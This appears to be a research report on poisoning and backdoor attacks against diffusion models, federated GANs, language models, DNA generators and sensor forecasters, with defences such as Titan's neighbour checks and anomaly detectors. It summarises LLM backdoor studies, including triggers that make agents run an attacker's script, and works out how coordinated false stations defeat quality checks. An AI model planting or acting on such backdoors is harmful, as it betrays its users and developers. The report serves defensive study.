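Suppose a company trains a diffusion model to generate vibration recordings for each type of machine fault. An attacker with write access to the training data adds a short burst to some recordings of healthy machines and labels them "bearing fault". If the result carried over to signals, the model would respond to a request for a bearing fault with some healthy-looking recordings that contain the burst, and some realistic fault recordings with the same burst, which no faulty machine produced.

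*BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark that includes many of these attacks, makes the same distinction between attacks that alter the diffusion steps and one that only mislabels part of the training set. This distinction is the first thing to check in any new result, because a high success rate from an attacker who ran the training is weak evidence of what someone with access only to a weather station could do.

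### How one participant can corrupt a shared generator

Federated learning gives an attacker another way in, because the shared model changes with every update a participant sends.

Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, simulated four hospitals jointly training a GAN to generate photographs of skin lesions. Each hospital had 1,000 images, its own generator, and its own discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The discriminators stayed at the hospitals. After each round of local training, the hospitals sent their generators' parameters to a server, which averaged them and sent the result back.

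Jin and Li assumed that one hospital was malicious and that trusted hardware enforced the training procedure, so the attacker could change only the images. The attacker pasted the same square of random colours into the bottom right corner of every image, covering 0.39% of the picture.

At the malicious hospital, real pictures had the square and generated ones did not. The discriminator learned to separate them by the square alone, and its loss fell almost to zero near the start of training. Its feedback then gave the local generator no information about skin, so the generator got worse. The server spread the damage by averaging this generator with the other three and sending the result to every hospital.

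The averaging follows the formula

$$G_{\text{server}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i$$

where $G_i$ stands for the parameters from participant $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, here 1/4. If the three honest hospitals send the value 1 for some parameter and the malicious one sends 5, the server gets

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1+1+1+5)=2$$

With 100 equal participants, the same false value would give only 1.04. But each of Jin and Li's 200 rounds started from the shared generator, so the honest participants began the next round from a model that was already a little wrong.

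The attack raised the FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, from 121.76 to 393.86, and the generated images no longer looked like skin lesions. Jin and Li call this a backdoor, but by this report's definition it is general degradation, because the shared generator fails for everyone without a trigger.

Their defence has two parts. In the first, each participant reports its generator's loss to the server, which starts flagging outliers after ten rounds. A participant's $k$-th flag multiplies its weight by $0.9^k$, so each flag cuts a larger fraction than the last. After ten flags, a hospital that started with a quarter of the total weight has about 0.1% if the server never flags the others, and its false value of 5 moves the average from 1 to only 1.004. The second part is a different training objective for the local GANs, which makes it harder for a discriminator to rely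 on the square alone.

Detection alone brought the FID back to 131.72. The new objective alone gave 110.40, although the square remained visible in some pictures, and both together gave 102.53. This last score is better than the GAN's score without any attack, probably because the new objective makes training more stable in general. Jin and Li don't report the new objective's FID without an attack, so it isn't clear how much damage remained.

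This attacker was also easy to catch because every image carried the square and the losses looked abnormal from the start. An attacker who marked one image in ten might do less harm but be harder to catch. The defence also assumes that participants report their losses honestly and that fewer than half are malicious.

Sensor networks usually have far more than four participants. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning over wireless networks, where the server picks a few devices each round and gives them equal weight. If it picks 10 devices out of 1,000, a single malicious device contributes 10% of the average in one round in 100 and has no influence in the others. As in Jin and Li's experiment, the malicious devices can alter only their own data. However, the shared model is a classifier, and the attacker uses a diffusion model to make plausible false data. The study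 therefore shows how such an attacker might work, but not what would happen to a shared generator.

### Synthetic data as a carrier

Developers often use generators to produce training data for other models, especially when real examples are rare or private. The simplest problem a poisoned generator can pass on is poor quality. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, a longer version of their study, Jin and Li (2023) trained classifiers on a few real medical images plus 1,000 synthetic ones per class. With chest X-rays, the classifiers trained with the attacked generator's images were the least accurate, below those trained without synthetic images. With skin lesions, the same happened once there were more than 200 real images per class. A developer who compares accuracy with and without the synthetic data would notice this.

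A working backdoor would be harder to notice, but whether a generator passes one on is less settled. Pan and colleagues trained a classifier on the poisoned pictures directly, and another on pictures from a generator that had learned from them. They then pasted the patch on test pictures and counted how often the classifier gave the attacker's answer:

| Training pictures and type of patch | Share poisoned | Classifier trained directly | Classifier trained on generated pictures |
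|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, first patch | 1% | 87.1% | 0.65% |
| ImageNette, first patch | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Caltech15, second patch | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, second patch | 5% | 95.9% | 64.8% |

The generator weakened the backdoor every time, and in the first row it almost removed it. Pan and colleagues see this as a possible defence, but the Caltech15 rows show that it would be unreliable. It also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, by about 2.5 percentage points in the first row and 9 in the third.

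They attribute the result in the first row to the patched garbage trucks. At low poisoning rates, most patched output shows the right object, so the classifier is trained on the patch together with a correct label. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one TEMPO-Diffusion attack the labels are correct and the backdoor is still often passed on.

### A generator built to poison its users

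In TEMPO-Diffusion, the attacker trains a diffusion model, controlling both the data and the training procedure, and publishes it. A developer downloads the model to produce extra training images. After that, the attacker has no access to the model or its starting noise. Aiken and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, on German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, and on CALISA, their own collection of 40 types of Canadian and US signs.

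The attacker picks one class and pairs a small pattern in the noise with pictures that contain a magenta square. For all other classes, the training pairs the same pattern with the correct picture, so the model learns to ignore it there. The pattern also matters only during part of the denoising, which was between steps 750 and 250 in the main experiments. Patterns confined to the last 500 steps mostly failed, apparently because by then it is too late to change what the picture shows.

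Even if nobody inserts the pattern after training, the model draws the magenta square in some of the pictures when a user asks for the chosen class, probably because random noise sometimes comes close enough to the pattern. On GTSRB, a pattern of 4 by 4 pixels produced the square in about 15% of pictures and one of 8 by 8 pixels in about 1%, which fits this explanation because a larger pattern would be less likely to turn up by chance.

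The attacker can choose what the square appears on. In the "all-to-one" version, a request for the attacker's class sometimes returns a picture of another class with the square, and the developer labels it as the attacker's class. In the "same-class" version, the picture shows the right object but has the square added. The table gives results for standard sampling, then for a faster method that skips steps. The last column is the share of square-marked test pictures that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class.

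| Dataset and version | Chosen-class pictures with the square | Classifier gives the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, all-to-one | 15.0%, 11.7% | 95.0%, 69.4% |
| CIFAR10, same-class | 8.8%, 10.2% | 96.5%, 49.2% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2%, 7.8% | 98.5%, 79.0% |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5%, 10.9% | 28.4%, 17.6% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4%, 14.8% | 86.9%, 96.5% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7%, 13.3% | 64.4%, 28.6% |

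Without the attack, the last column would be between 0.7% and 11.6%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 5 percentage points on CIFAR10 and by about 2 points at most on the traffic signs. (For CIFAR10, the text of the paper gives a larger drop, of about 12%.)

A small number of bad pictures produced these results. For GTSRB, Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of 43 signs. If 6.2% of one class carried the square, then 62 of the 43,000 pictures (0.14%) were enough to make the classifier give the attacker's answer 98.5% of the time. A classifier very easily learns a bright square that appears under only one label.

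Only the same-class results conflict with Pan and colleagues' explanation, because the classifier learned to treat the square as a sign of the class even though every label was correct. The two studies used different patches, pictures and generators, so it is hard to say why the backdoor survived in one and nearly vanished in part of the other. The magenta square is unusually conspicuous, and on CIFAR10 it covers a sixteenth of the picture. Aiken and colleagues chose it so that a program could count it, and didn't test subtler marks.

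They also tried to build a backdoor that affects only one class of object, but the square misled the classifier on other classes too. They describe a developer who adds generated pictures to real ones, but they trained their classifiers on generated pictures alone. Real pictures would dilute the poison. A developer who looked through the 1,000 pictures of one sign would also find the magenta squares within minutes, particularly in the all-to-one version, where the square sits on the wrong sign.

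### From a van's camera to a stop sign

Suppose a delivery company wants its vans to read traffic signs from camera images. It has few photographs of 45 mph signs, so it uses a diffusion model to generate a thousand more and trains a classifier on them. An attacker wants the classifier to read a stop sign with a magenta sticker as a 45 mph sign. They can either slip altered, mislabelled photographs into the archive the company uses to train its own generator, or publish a poisoned generator and wait for the company to download it.

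| Step | Altered photographs in the archive | Poisoned generator for download |
|---|---|---|
| The poison reaches the generator | Assumed: Pan and colleagues put the pictures straight into the training set | Assumed: Aiken and colleagues trained the generator themselves |
| The generator draws stickers on request for one sign | Shown for garbage trucks and other objects, not for traffic signs | Shown for traffic signs |
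| The classifier learns that the sticker means 45 mph | Shown for other objects, with success from 0.65% to 65% | Shown for traffic signs, with 87% to 97% success on CALISA in the all-to-one version |
| A sticker on a real stop sign fools the classifier | Not tested | Not tested |
| The van drives through the junction | Not tested | Not tested |

Someone who can only tamper with the vans' cameras or edit their archive is limited to the middle column, where the backdoor often doesn't reach the classifier. The right-hand column has the stronger results, but the attacker there doesn't need to go near a camera until putting up the sticker.

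There is some evidence that a physical sticker could work. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chen and colleagues in which poisoning attacks also worked with objects in the real world, but those attacks poisoned classifiers directly rather than through a generator. A van would also photograph the stop sign many times as it approached, at first from so far away that the sticker would cover only a pixel or two. The experiments instead tested one picture at a time, with the mark already in it.

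## How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

In the traffic-sign experiments, 62 marked pictures among 43,000 were enough to mislead a classifier. Pan and colleagues altered 10% of their pictures, and BackTime, the attack on traffic forecasts, poisoned 3% of the time steps in its data. Each figure was measured at only one dataset size. How much data an attacker would need to poison in a larger dataset depends on whether success is determined by the percentage of data poisoned or the number of poisoned examples.

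Suppose 500 false records are enough to poison a dataset of 100,000. If success depends on the share of records that are false, an attacker would need 50,000 to poison a dataset of ten million, so a larger dataset gives some protection. If success depends on the absolute number, 500 would be enough for the larger dataset too.

For attacks without a trigger, the share matters, because the shift in an average is proportional to it however large the archive is. A backdoor is different because genuine data may hardly ever contain the trigger. Let $k$ be the number of poisoned examples, $N$ the number of genuine ones, and $\rho$ the share of genuine examples that contain something the model can't distinguish from the trigger. Of all the examples that seem to contain the trigger, the attacker supplies a share

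$$s=\frac{k}{k+\rho N}$$

If $\rho$ is zero, $s$ is 1 regardless of dataset size, and the attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. If genuine lookalikes far outnumber the poisoned examples, $s$ is roughly $k/(\rho N)$, so doubling the dataset halves $s$. Both hypotheses can therefore be right for different triggers.

### 250 documents among billions of words

The best evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens.

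The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, rose by more than 50.

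The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more data. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

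They tested a wider range by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of harmless examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But the added examples were unrelated to harmful requests, and the number of examples that taught the model to refuse such requests always equaled the number of poisoned ones. The experiment shows that unrelated data barely dilute a backdoor, but it didn't test what would happen if refusal examples outnumbered poisoned ones.

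How poisoned examples are distributed during training also matters a little. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples to teach a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each time it adjusts its parameters. This may be because the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data.

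Souly and colleagues tested only a few kinds of behaviour, and they acknowledge that more complex ones might need more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

### A much larger dose with weaker results

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and included the training that follows pretraining. They pretrained three language models on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's script.

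One trigger was an ordinary file path containing the name of a company. The other was a string of ten unusual dots, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens in the first stage of training. The table gives the results for documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, the more effective of two ways of writing them.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with the file path | Success with the dots |
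|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The scoring favors the attacker because each test gave the agent 32 attempts and counted as a success if any of them produced a malicious command. If the attempts were independent, an attack that made the agent run the script once in 300 attempts on average would succeed in about 10% of tests.

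A rate of 0.1% here means 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. With the dots as the trigger, even this many had little effect on the two smaller models. The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs therefore depends on the trigger, the wording of the poison and the size of the model.

These results are consistent with the finding that the amount of poisoned data a given attack needs stays about the same as the dataset grows. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so lowering the share of poisoned data always lowered the amount too. At the lowest rate, 0.0005% of tokens, the poison was about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The largest model still ran the script in some tests, but this result comes from a single training run.

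### A dose curve with a threshold

An attack can also appear to fail until the share of poisoned data crosses a threshold. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested three triggers in each of two models that generate DNA sequences. None had a detectable effect when poisoned sequences made up less than about 0.35% of all the sequences the model had been trained on.

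The success rate then rose steeply. For one trigger, it went from 2% at a dose of 0.35% to 14% at 0.42%, and passed 80% by about 0.6%. By 1%, five of the six combinations of trigger and model had levelled off above 90%. The sixth never worked, apparently because its trigger ended in a fragment that is very common in genuine data, which made $\rho$ in the formula too large.

Koilakos and colleagues measured the curve at successive points in the same training runs, while steadily raising the amount of poison. The share and the number of poisoned examples rose together, so the results don't show whether an attacker needs a minimum share of 0.35% or a minimum number of examples. The scoring may also exaggerate the steepness of the curve, because outputs that reproduced only part of the attacker's sequence scored nothing.

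If forecasters behave the same way, a developer who tests one low dose and finds no effect should not assume that twice the dose is also harmless.

### What 3% of a traffic record means

All three of these studies used models that sample their output, and none used sensor data. The experiments on sensor data used models that give a single forecast, and the poisoning rates reported in those experiments are easy to misread.

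*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences, uses two rates to describe how much data BackTime poisons: the share of starting moments the attacker chooses (3% in the study) and the share of channels (30%). For each chosen moment, the attacker alters 11 readings on each chosen channel.

The training part of PEMS03, the Californian traffic dataset, has about 15,700 time steps, so 3% is about 470 insertion points. If the insertions don't overlap, they cover about 5,200 steps, or a third of the training part. On 107 of the 358 channels, they alter roughly 550,000 of 5.6 million readings, or 10%.

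The 10% is an upper limit. BackTime's published algorithm simply takes the moments with the largest forecast errors, and a forecast that is badly wrong at 17:00 is probably also wrong at 17:05. A run of $m$ neighbouring moments covers $m+10$ steps instead of $11m$. If the 470 moments came in runs of ten, the attack would alter only about 2% of all readings. (An attacker would have good reason to keep them apart, since overlapping insertions overwrite each other.)

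The same attack can therefore have very different poisoning rates. The table assumes that windows don't overlap and that each contains 12 past readings and 12 later ones.

| What is counted | Share poisoned |
|---|---|
| Starting moments | 3% |
| Time steps with an altered reading on some channel | 33% |
| All individual readings | 10% |
| Windows that contain any altered reading | Up to 100% |
| Windows with the whole trigger as input and the whole pattern as target | 3% |

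The fourth row is so high because each insertion affects 34 overlapping windows. Insertions occur about every 33 steps, so almost every window is poisoned.

A low poisoning rate can also mean a large number of false readings. Suppose an attacker controls 5 of 1,000 sensors, and every sensor reports once every five minutes for a year. The attacker supplies 525,600 readings, or 0.5% of the data. With one 11-step insertion per hour in each sensor's data, the attacker could plant 43,800 complete copies of the trigger and its target pattern.

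If the operator then adds 9,000 honest sensors, the attacker's share of the data falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, but the number of poisoned copies stays the same. If the operator instead adds nine more years of data and the attacker keeps control of the sensors, the share stays at 0.5% and the number of copies grows tenfold. Adding honest sensors therefore weakens the attack only if its success depends on the share. A longer record doesn't weaken the attack in either case, and it helps the attacker if success depends on the number of copies.

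If 250 insertions were enough to poison a forecaster, as 250 documents were for a language model, one sensor could supply them in under ten days. The altered readings would make up 0.0026% of the year's data from 1,000 sensors. No experiment on sensor data supports a number that low. BackTime still worked when it poisoned half its usual number of moments, or about 235 on the PEMS03 dataset, but it altered many channels at each one. That test also reduced the number of poisoned moments and their share of the data at the same time, and no published study of time-series models seems to have held the number fixed while enlarging the dataset.

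### Why readings may behave differently from text

A trigger phrase in text can be a string that nobody would otherwise write, so $\rho$ is practically zero. Sensor readings are continuous, and BackTime keeps its trigger small enough to pass for ordinary noise. As a trigger becomes more like noise, a larger share of genuine windows resemble it. Making a trigger harder for an inspector to spot may therefore also make the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs grow with the dataset.

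Take 250 poisoned windows and two possible triggers:

| Genuine windows that resemble the trigger | Attacker's share $s$, 1 million windows | Attacker's share $s$, 100 million windows |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.6% | 71% |
| One in 10,000 | 71% | 2.4% |

A forecaster that minimises squared error predicts the average of what followed the trigger in training. If traffic would otherwise stay level and the attacker wants a false rise of 40 vehicles, an $s$ of 71% gives a rise of about 29 vehicles, while an $s$ of 2.4% gives a rise of one vehicle, too small to notice. A model that samples its forecasts would instead produce the full rise in about 71% of them in the first case and 2.4% in the second. A forecaster that minimises absolute error predicts the median, so its forecast could jump from no rise to the full rise once $s$ passes one half. All this assumes that the models fit their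 data well and can't distinguish the lookalikes from the real trigger.

Overlapping windows make it harder to decide what counts as one example, since each insertion touches 34 windows but only one contains everything the attacker wants the model to learn. If the developer slides the window forward 12 steps at a time instead of one, most insertions never appear in a complete example, even though the archive contains just as many false readings. The developer may also train on the same archive several times, exposing the model to the same false readings on each pass.

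False values can be a small part of what a forecasting model has to predict in a poisoned window, whereas a large part of each poisoned text document is the gibberish the model is meant to learn. In BackTime's clearest traffic examples, the target pattern fills 7 of the 12 future steps on 30% of the channels, or about 17% of the values averaged in the training error. With one poisoned channel out of 358, the share would be less than 0.2%. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar dilution across channels, which makes poisoned windows hard for a defender to find. The dilution could also make these windows harder for a model to learn from, although a model that forecasts each channel separately would largely avoid the problem.

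Some developers also average the readings before training. The trigger of 212, 186, 215 and 187 vehicles that follows a genuine count of 200 has a mean of exactly 200, because BackTime encourages triggers whose deviations cancel out. Training on hourly averages would therefore erase the trigger, however many copies the attacker had planted. The target pattern would partly survive, but the trigger that activates it would be gone.

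Some of these differences favour the attacker. A forecasting model needs to learn only a short curve, and existing attacks have planted such curves in datasets with far fewer readings than the smallest language model had training tokens. An attacker could need fewer than 250 insertions or far more.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could train the same forecaster on datasets of increasing size, once with a fixed number of insertions and once with a fixed share:

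| Genuine windows | Insertions, number held fixed | Insertions, share held at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 million | 250 | 2,500 |
| 10 million | 250 | 25,000 |

If success depends on the number of poisoned samples, attack error should stay about the same down the middle column. If it depends on their share of the data, attack error should rise down the middle column and stay level down the last one. The model and the number of passes through the data would have to stay the same throughout. As a control, a model trained on clean data should be given the same triggers.

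Collecting enough data shouldn't be difficult. If the forecaster reads one detector at a time, 1,000 traffic detectors produce ten million five-minute windows in about five weeks. A second version should keep the number of detectors fixed and lengthen the record, because more detectors and a longer record add different kinds of genuine data.

The most useful variation would be to run the whole experiment twice, once with a trigger that almost never appears in genuine data and once with one that resembles everyday fluctuations. The formula predicts that the number of poisoned examples will matter for the rare trigger and their share of the training data for the common one. Another useful test would be to repeat the experiment on a model that samples its forecasts and count how many follow the target pattern.

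Researchers could save computing time by planting several backdoors in one model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a language model on 210 billion tokens. One experiment replicated an earlier poisoning attack, using 235 million tokens of poisoned data. They also developed a test for interference between experiments and found negligible interference in their case.

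A forecaster could similarly learn five triggers in one run, each planted a different number of times. Interference is a bigger risk with sensor readings, because the model may not distinguish between two small wiggles in a traffic count, so a trigger planted 1,000 times could make one planted 50 times appear to work. Researchers would have to check for this by training a few models with a single trigger each. They would also have to swap the doses between triggers, so that they don't attribute a trigger's success to its dose when its wiggle was just easy to learn.

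## Can corrupted readings be found before training?

Checks that use only the readings can find values that are impossible, contradict another measurement, or differ sharply from those of nearby sensors. They usually miss small changes and false readings that agree with one another. The evidence comes from weather stations, traffic detectors and wearables, but none of the studies trained a generative model on the cleaned data.

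Weather services rely heavily on such checks because many now use internet-connected home weather stations, which people install wherever they like. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) has used readings from these stations to correct its public forecasts since March 2018, according to slides by Aspelien, Lussana and colleagues (2018). It checks the readings with Titan, a free program described in *TITAN automatic spatial quality control of meteorological in-situ observations* (Båserud, Lussana and colleagues, 2020). Titan runs all the readings for one moment through a series of tests. When a reading fails a test, Titan marks it as bad and doesn't run the remaining tests on it.

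### Limits and physical laws

The simplest test is a range check, and Titan has two. One compares the reading with the sensor's range as stated by the manufacturer, and the other with the normal range for the month. A reading of 70 °C fails the manufacturer's limits and must be an error. A reading of 15 °C in a Norwegian January might fail only the monthly limits, and Båserud and colleagues point out that such a reading may be a genuine extreme.

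A rate-of-change limit compares a reading with earlier ones from the same sensor. A developer might reject any rise of more than three degrees in ten minutes, which might have caught the sudden jumps at the Paris airport. But a thunderstorm can change the temperature just as fast, and an attacker who adds 0.1 degrees a day stays far below the limit, even though the readings are three degrees off after a month. Titan's tests don't include such a limit. Titan treats each moment separately, which lets it cope with amateur stations that come and go.

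Physical consistency checks compare quantities that depend on one another. Titan can discard rain readings from unheated gauges when the temperature is below freezing, because snow collects in the gauge and registers only when it melts. In a water plant, the change in a tank's level has to match the flow in and out. If a tank has a base of two square metres and a pump adds one cubic metre an hour with the outlet closed, the level must rise by 50 centimetres an hour. An attacker who controls only the level sensor can't report a steady level without contradicting the flow meter, but an intruder in the gateway can change both readings.

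### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours

Titan's "buddy check" compares each reading with the average reading from the other stations in a box around it. For temperature, the program first adjusts the neighbours' readings to the tested station's altitude, at 0.65 degrees per 100 metres. It then divides the difference by the neighbours' standard deviation and flags the reading if the result is too large. Slides from MET Norway give a radius of 10 kilometres and a minimum of four stations.

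One wild neighbour can distort an average, so other versions of this check use the median. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the neighbours from their own median. The score of a reading $x$ is

$$z = 0.6745 \times \frac{x-\text{median}}{\text{MAD}}$$

The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the readings follow a bell curve. Suppose a station reports 22 °C while its seven neighbours report 17.0, 17.5, 17.6, 18.0, 18.3, 18.5 and 19.1 °C. The neighbours' median is 18 °C and their MAD is 0.5 °C, so the station's score is 0.6745 × 4/0.5, or about 5.4. Båserud and colleagues cite a rule from climatology that treats anything more than five standard deviations from the mean as an outlier, and a cut-off of 5 on this score would reject the 22 °C reading.

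Comparing a rain gauge with its neighbours can also reveal that it has been covered, which range and rate-of-change limits would miss. Titan checks only whether each gauge recorded rain, and users can set it to flag a dry gauge when, for example, 90% of its neighbours were wet. The farmers in Colorado tampered with several gauges, which would have weakened this comparison wherever those gauges were close together.

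### False neighbours

Aspelien and colleagues note that MET Norway needs several observations to trust amateur stations. An attacker can supply several. In the example above, suppose the attacker registers more stations nearby and has them all report 22 °C:

| False stations in total | Median of the tested station's neighbours | MAD | Score of a false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
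| 2 | 18.15 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 19.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Two false stations can get past a cut-off of 5, and three can get past a cut-off of 3.5, even though genuine stations still outnumber them by more than two to one. False readings hardly move the median at first, but they widen the spread. Scores based on the average and standard deviation fail even sooner, because adding a second false station cuts the false reading's score from 5.7 to 2.2.

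With seven false stations, each genuine station has six genuine neighbours and seven false ones, so the median is about 22 °C. If the false stations agree to within 0.2 degrees, every genuine station scores at least 9, and the program deletes all the genuine readings and keeps all the false ones.

Titan has some protection against this. The user can rank the sources so that the first round doesn't compare official stations with amateur ones. Titan can also compare readings with radar or weather model output, so false stations can't prevail simply by outnumbering real ones. A more elaborate neighbour test, the spatial consistency test, estimates what each station should report and how uncertain that estimate is. This test is stricter where stations are dense, so an attacker has more freedom where they are sparse.

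No one knows how well these tests work against coordinated attackers. MET Norway (2021) added artificial errors at random to real measurements to find out how large an error must be before the spatial consistency test detects it. Random errors don't agree with one another the way a coordinated attacker's would.

### The odd reading that is right

A neighbour check also rejects readings that are correct but unusual. Båserud and colleagues give the example of a perfect thermometer in a "cold pool" (a hollow where cold air collects) when the surrounding stations are far away in warmer air.

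Suppose the thermometer in the hollow reads −12 °C while its neighbours, 200 metres higher, have a median of −4 °C and a MAD of 0.8. Its score is −6.7. The altitude adjustment makes matters worse, because it assumes that lower places are warmer. It raises the neighbours' median to −2.7 °C, and the score becomes −7.8. (The spatial consistency test fits a temperature profile to the local stations instead of assuming one.)

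Deleting this reading can make sense for a weather map, because a map drawn from so few stations might show the cold pool as much larger than it is. Titan is meant to find readings that don't represent their surroundings, even if they are accurate. But a developer training a generator to produce realistic cold nights would want to keep the reading.

Checks of this kind remove a lot of data. In the slides, MET Norway reports removing about 21% of values from citizen stations and calls its approach conservative. Båserud and colleagues write that they treat citizen observations with caution, even though the overwhelming majority represent the actual weather. An archive may also not have gone through the same checks. In 2020, the observations MET Norway offered for public download had not gone through Titan.

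### Anomaly detectors on poisoned traffic data

BackTime, the backdoor attack on forecasts, changes readings so little that they would pass most range checks. Lin and colleagues therefore tested it against two learned anomaly detectors. GDN learns how channels depend on one another, predicts each channel from the related ones, and flags large errors. USAD compresses and reconstructs the readings, and flags stretches it reconstructs badly.

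Lin and colleagues trained both detectors, GDN and USAD, on a clean part of each dataset and ran them on the poisoned part. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned stretch gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across the five datasets, GDN's AUC ranged from 0.527 to 0.645 and USAD's from 0.498 to 0.539. GDN apparently did best on the weather data, and its AUC was at most 0.545 on the other four datasets.

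The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poisoned stretches found, is no more encouraging. USAD scored zero on four datasets, so it found no poisoned stretches at the threshold it used. GDN scored about 0.5 on four, but this may mean little. If BackTime's insertions don't overlap, they affect about a third of the time steps, and flagging every step would also score 0.5.

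These results show only that two general-purpose detectors failed. BackTime always adds the same target pattern to the last genuine reading, so on PEMS03 about 470 poisoned moments on 107 channels would give some 50,000 copies of one seven-step curve. A program that subtracts the starting level and searches for repeated shapes should find them easily, because genuine traffic hardly ever repeats so exactly. Lin and colleagues don't report trying this. An attacker could vary each copy a little, though the model might then learn the pattern less precisely.

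### Language models as inspectors

A developer could also ask a language model whether a record looks right. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (November 2025), using three collections of motion data from phones and watches: MotionSense, HHAR and WISDM. Each stretch of data is labelled with the wearer's activity, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs.

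The researchers poisoned the data by replacing correct labels with wrong ones. They then gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini a stretch of 100 readings (500 for WISDM) and its label. They prompted the model to act as an expert, reason step by step, decide whether the label was wrong and suggest the right one. Each prompt included zero, one or three correctly labelled examples of each activity. The table gives the range of scores across the three datasets.

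| Model and examples given | Wrong labels detected | Detected labels repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, none | 83–97% | 13–28% |
| Gemini, none | 90–97% | 16–32% |
| GPT-4, none | 97–100% | 83–97% |
| All three models, three per activity | 100% | 100% |

The detection scores are weak evidence that the models can find poisoned labels, because every label in the test was wrong. A program that answered "poisoned" every time would have scored 100%. Mithsara and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover false positives, which here would be correct labels that the models rejected. The repair scores are more informative, since a model has to recognise the activity to name it.

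The tests were also small. The detailed results cover 30 combinations of true and false label for each dataset, so a score of 90% means 27 out of 30. A method that misses nearly one case in ten could still score 30 out of 30.

Mithsara and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperforms traditional methods on all three datasets. GPT-4 got a perfect repair score on each dataset with one example per activity. But a simple nearest-neighbour method, which gives each reading the label of the most similar ones in its training data, also got a perfect score on MotionSense and HHAR. It scored 63% on WISDM and needed about 41,000 labelled readings per activity for training.

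After training, the nearest-neighbour method takes about a hundredth of a second. With three examples per activity, GPT-4 took 12 to 21 seconds per answer and wrote 1,700 to 2,600 characters. MotionSense records 50 readings a second, so a stretch of 100 readings covers two seconds. Checking one person's data for one day would take 43,200 requests. Run one after another at 21 seconds each, they would take more than ten days. Longer stretches help, and GPT-4 processed WISDM data about twice as fast as it arrived. Each request also sends someone's movement data to an outside company.

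All three models are now old, and newer ones may need fewer examples. The study shows that a language model can often tell sitting from jogging, which helps against false labels. But because the study altered no readings, it doesn't show whether a language model could spot a false temperature in a plausible series.

### Searching for planted associations

Associative poisoning changes how often two values occur together but not how often each occurs, so checks on single channels cannot find it and a developer has to look at pairs of channels. Mohus and colleagues expect ordinary outlier detection to miss it too, because the attack changes only one feature in each altered record.

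Testing every pair of channels takes a manageable amount of computation but may produce too many false alarms to check. A network with 1,000 channels has 499,500 pairs. If a test compares each pair with an older, trusted copy of the data and wrongly reports a change 1% of the time, it produces about 5,000 false alarms. Mohus and colleagues suggest that an expert could briefly audit the most suspicious pairs. At one minute per pair, checking 5,000 pairs for a single planted association would take about 83 hours.

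A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole network below 5%, each test can raise one only about once in ten million times. A change in a correlation must then exceed 5.3 times its sampling error to be flagged. With 10,000 independent records in each copy, this threshold is about 0.075, so a planted correlation of 0.2 would still stand out clearly.

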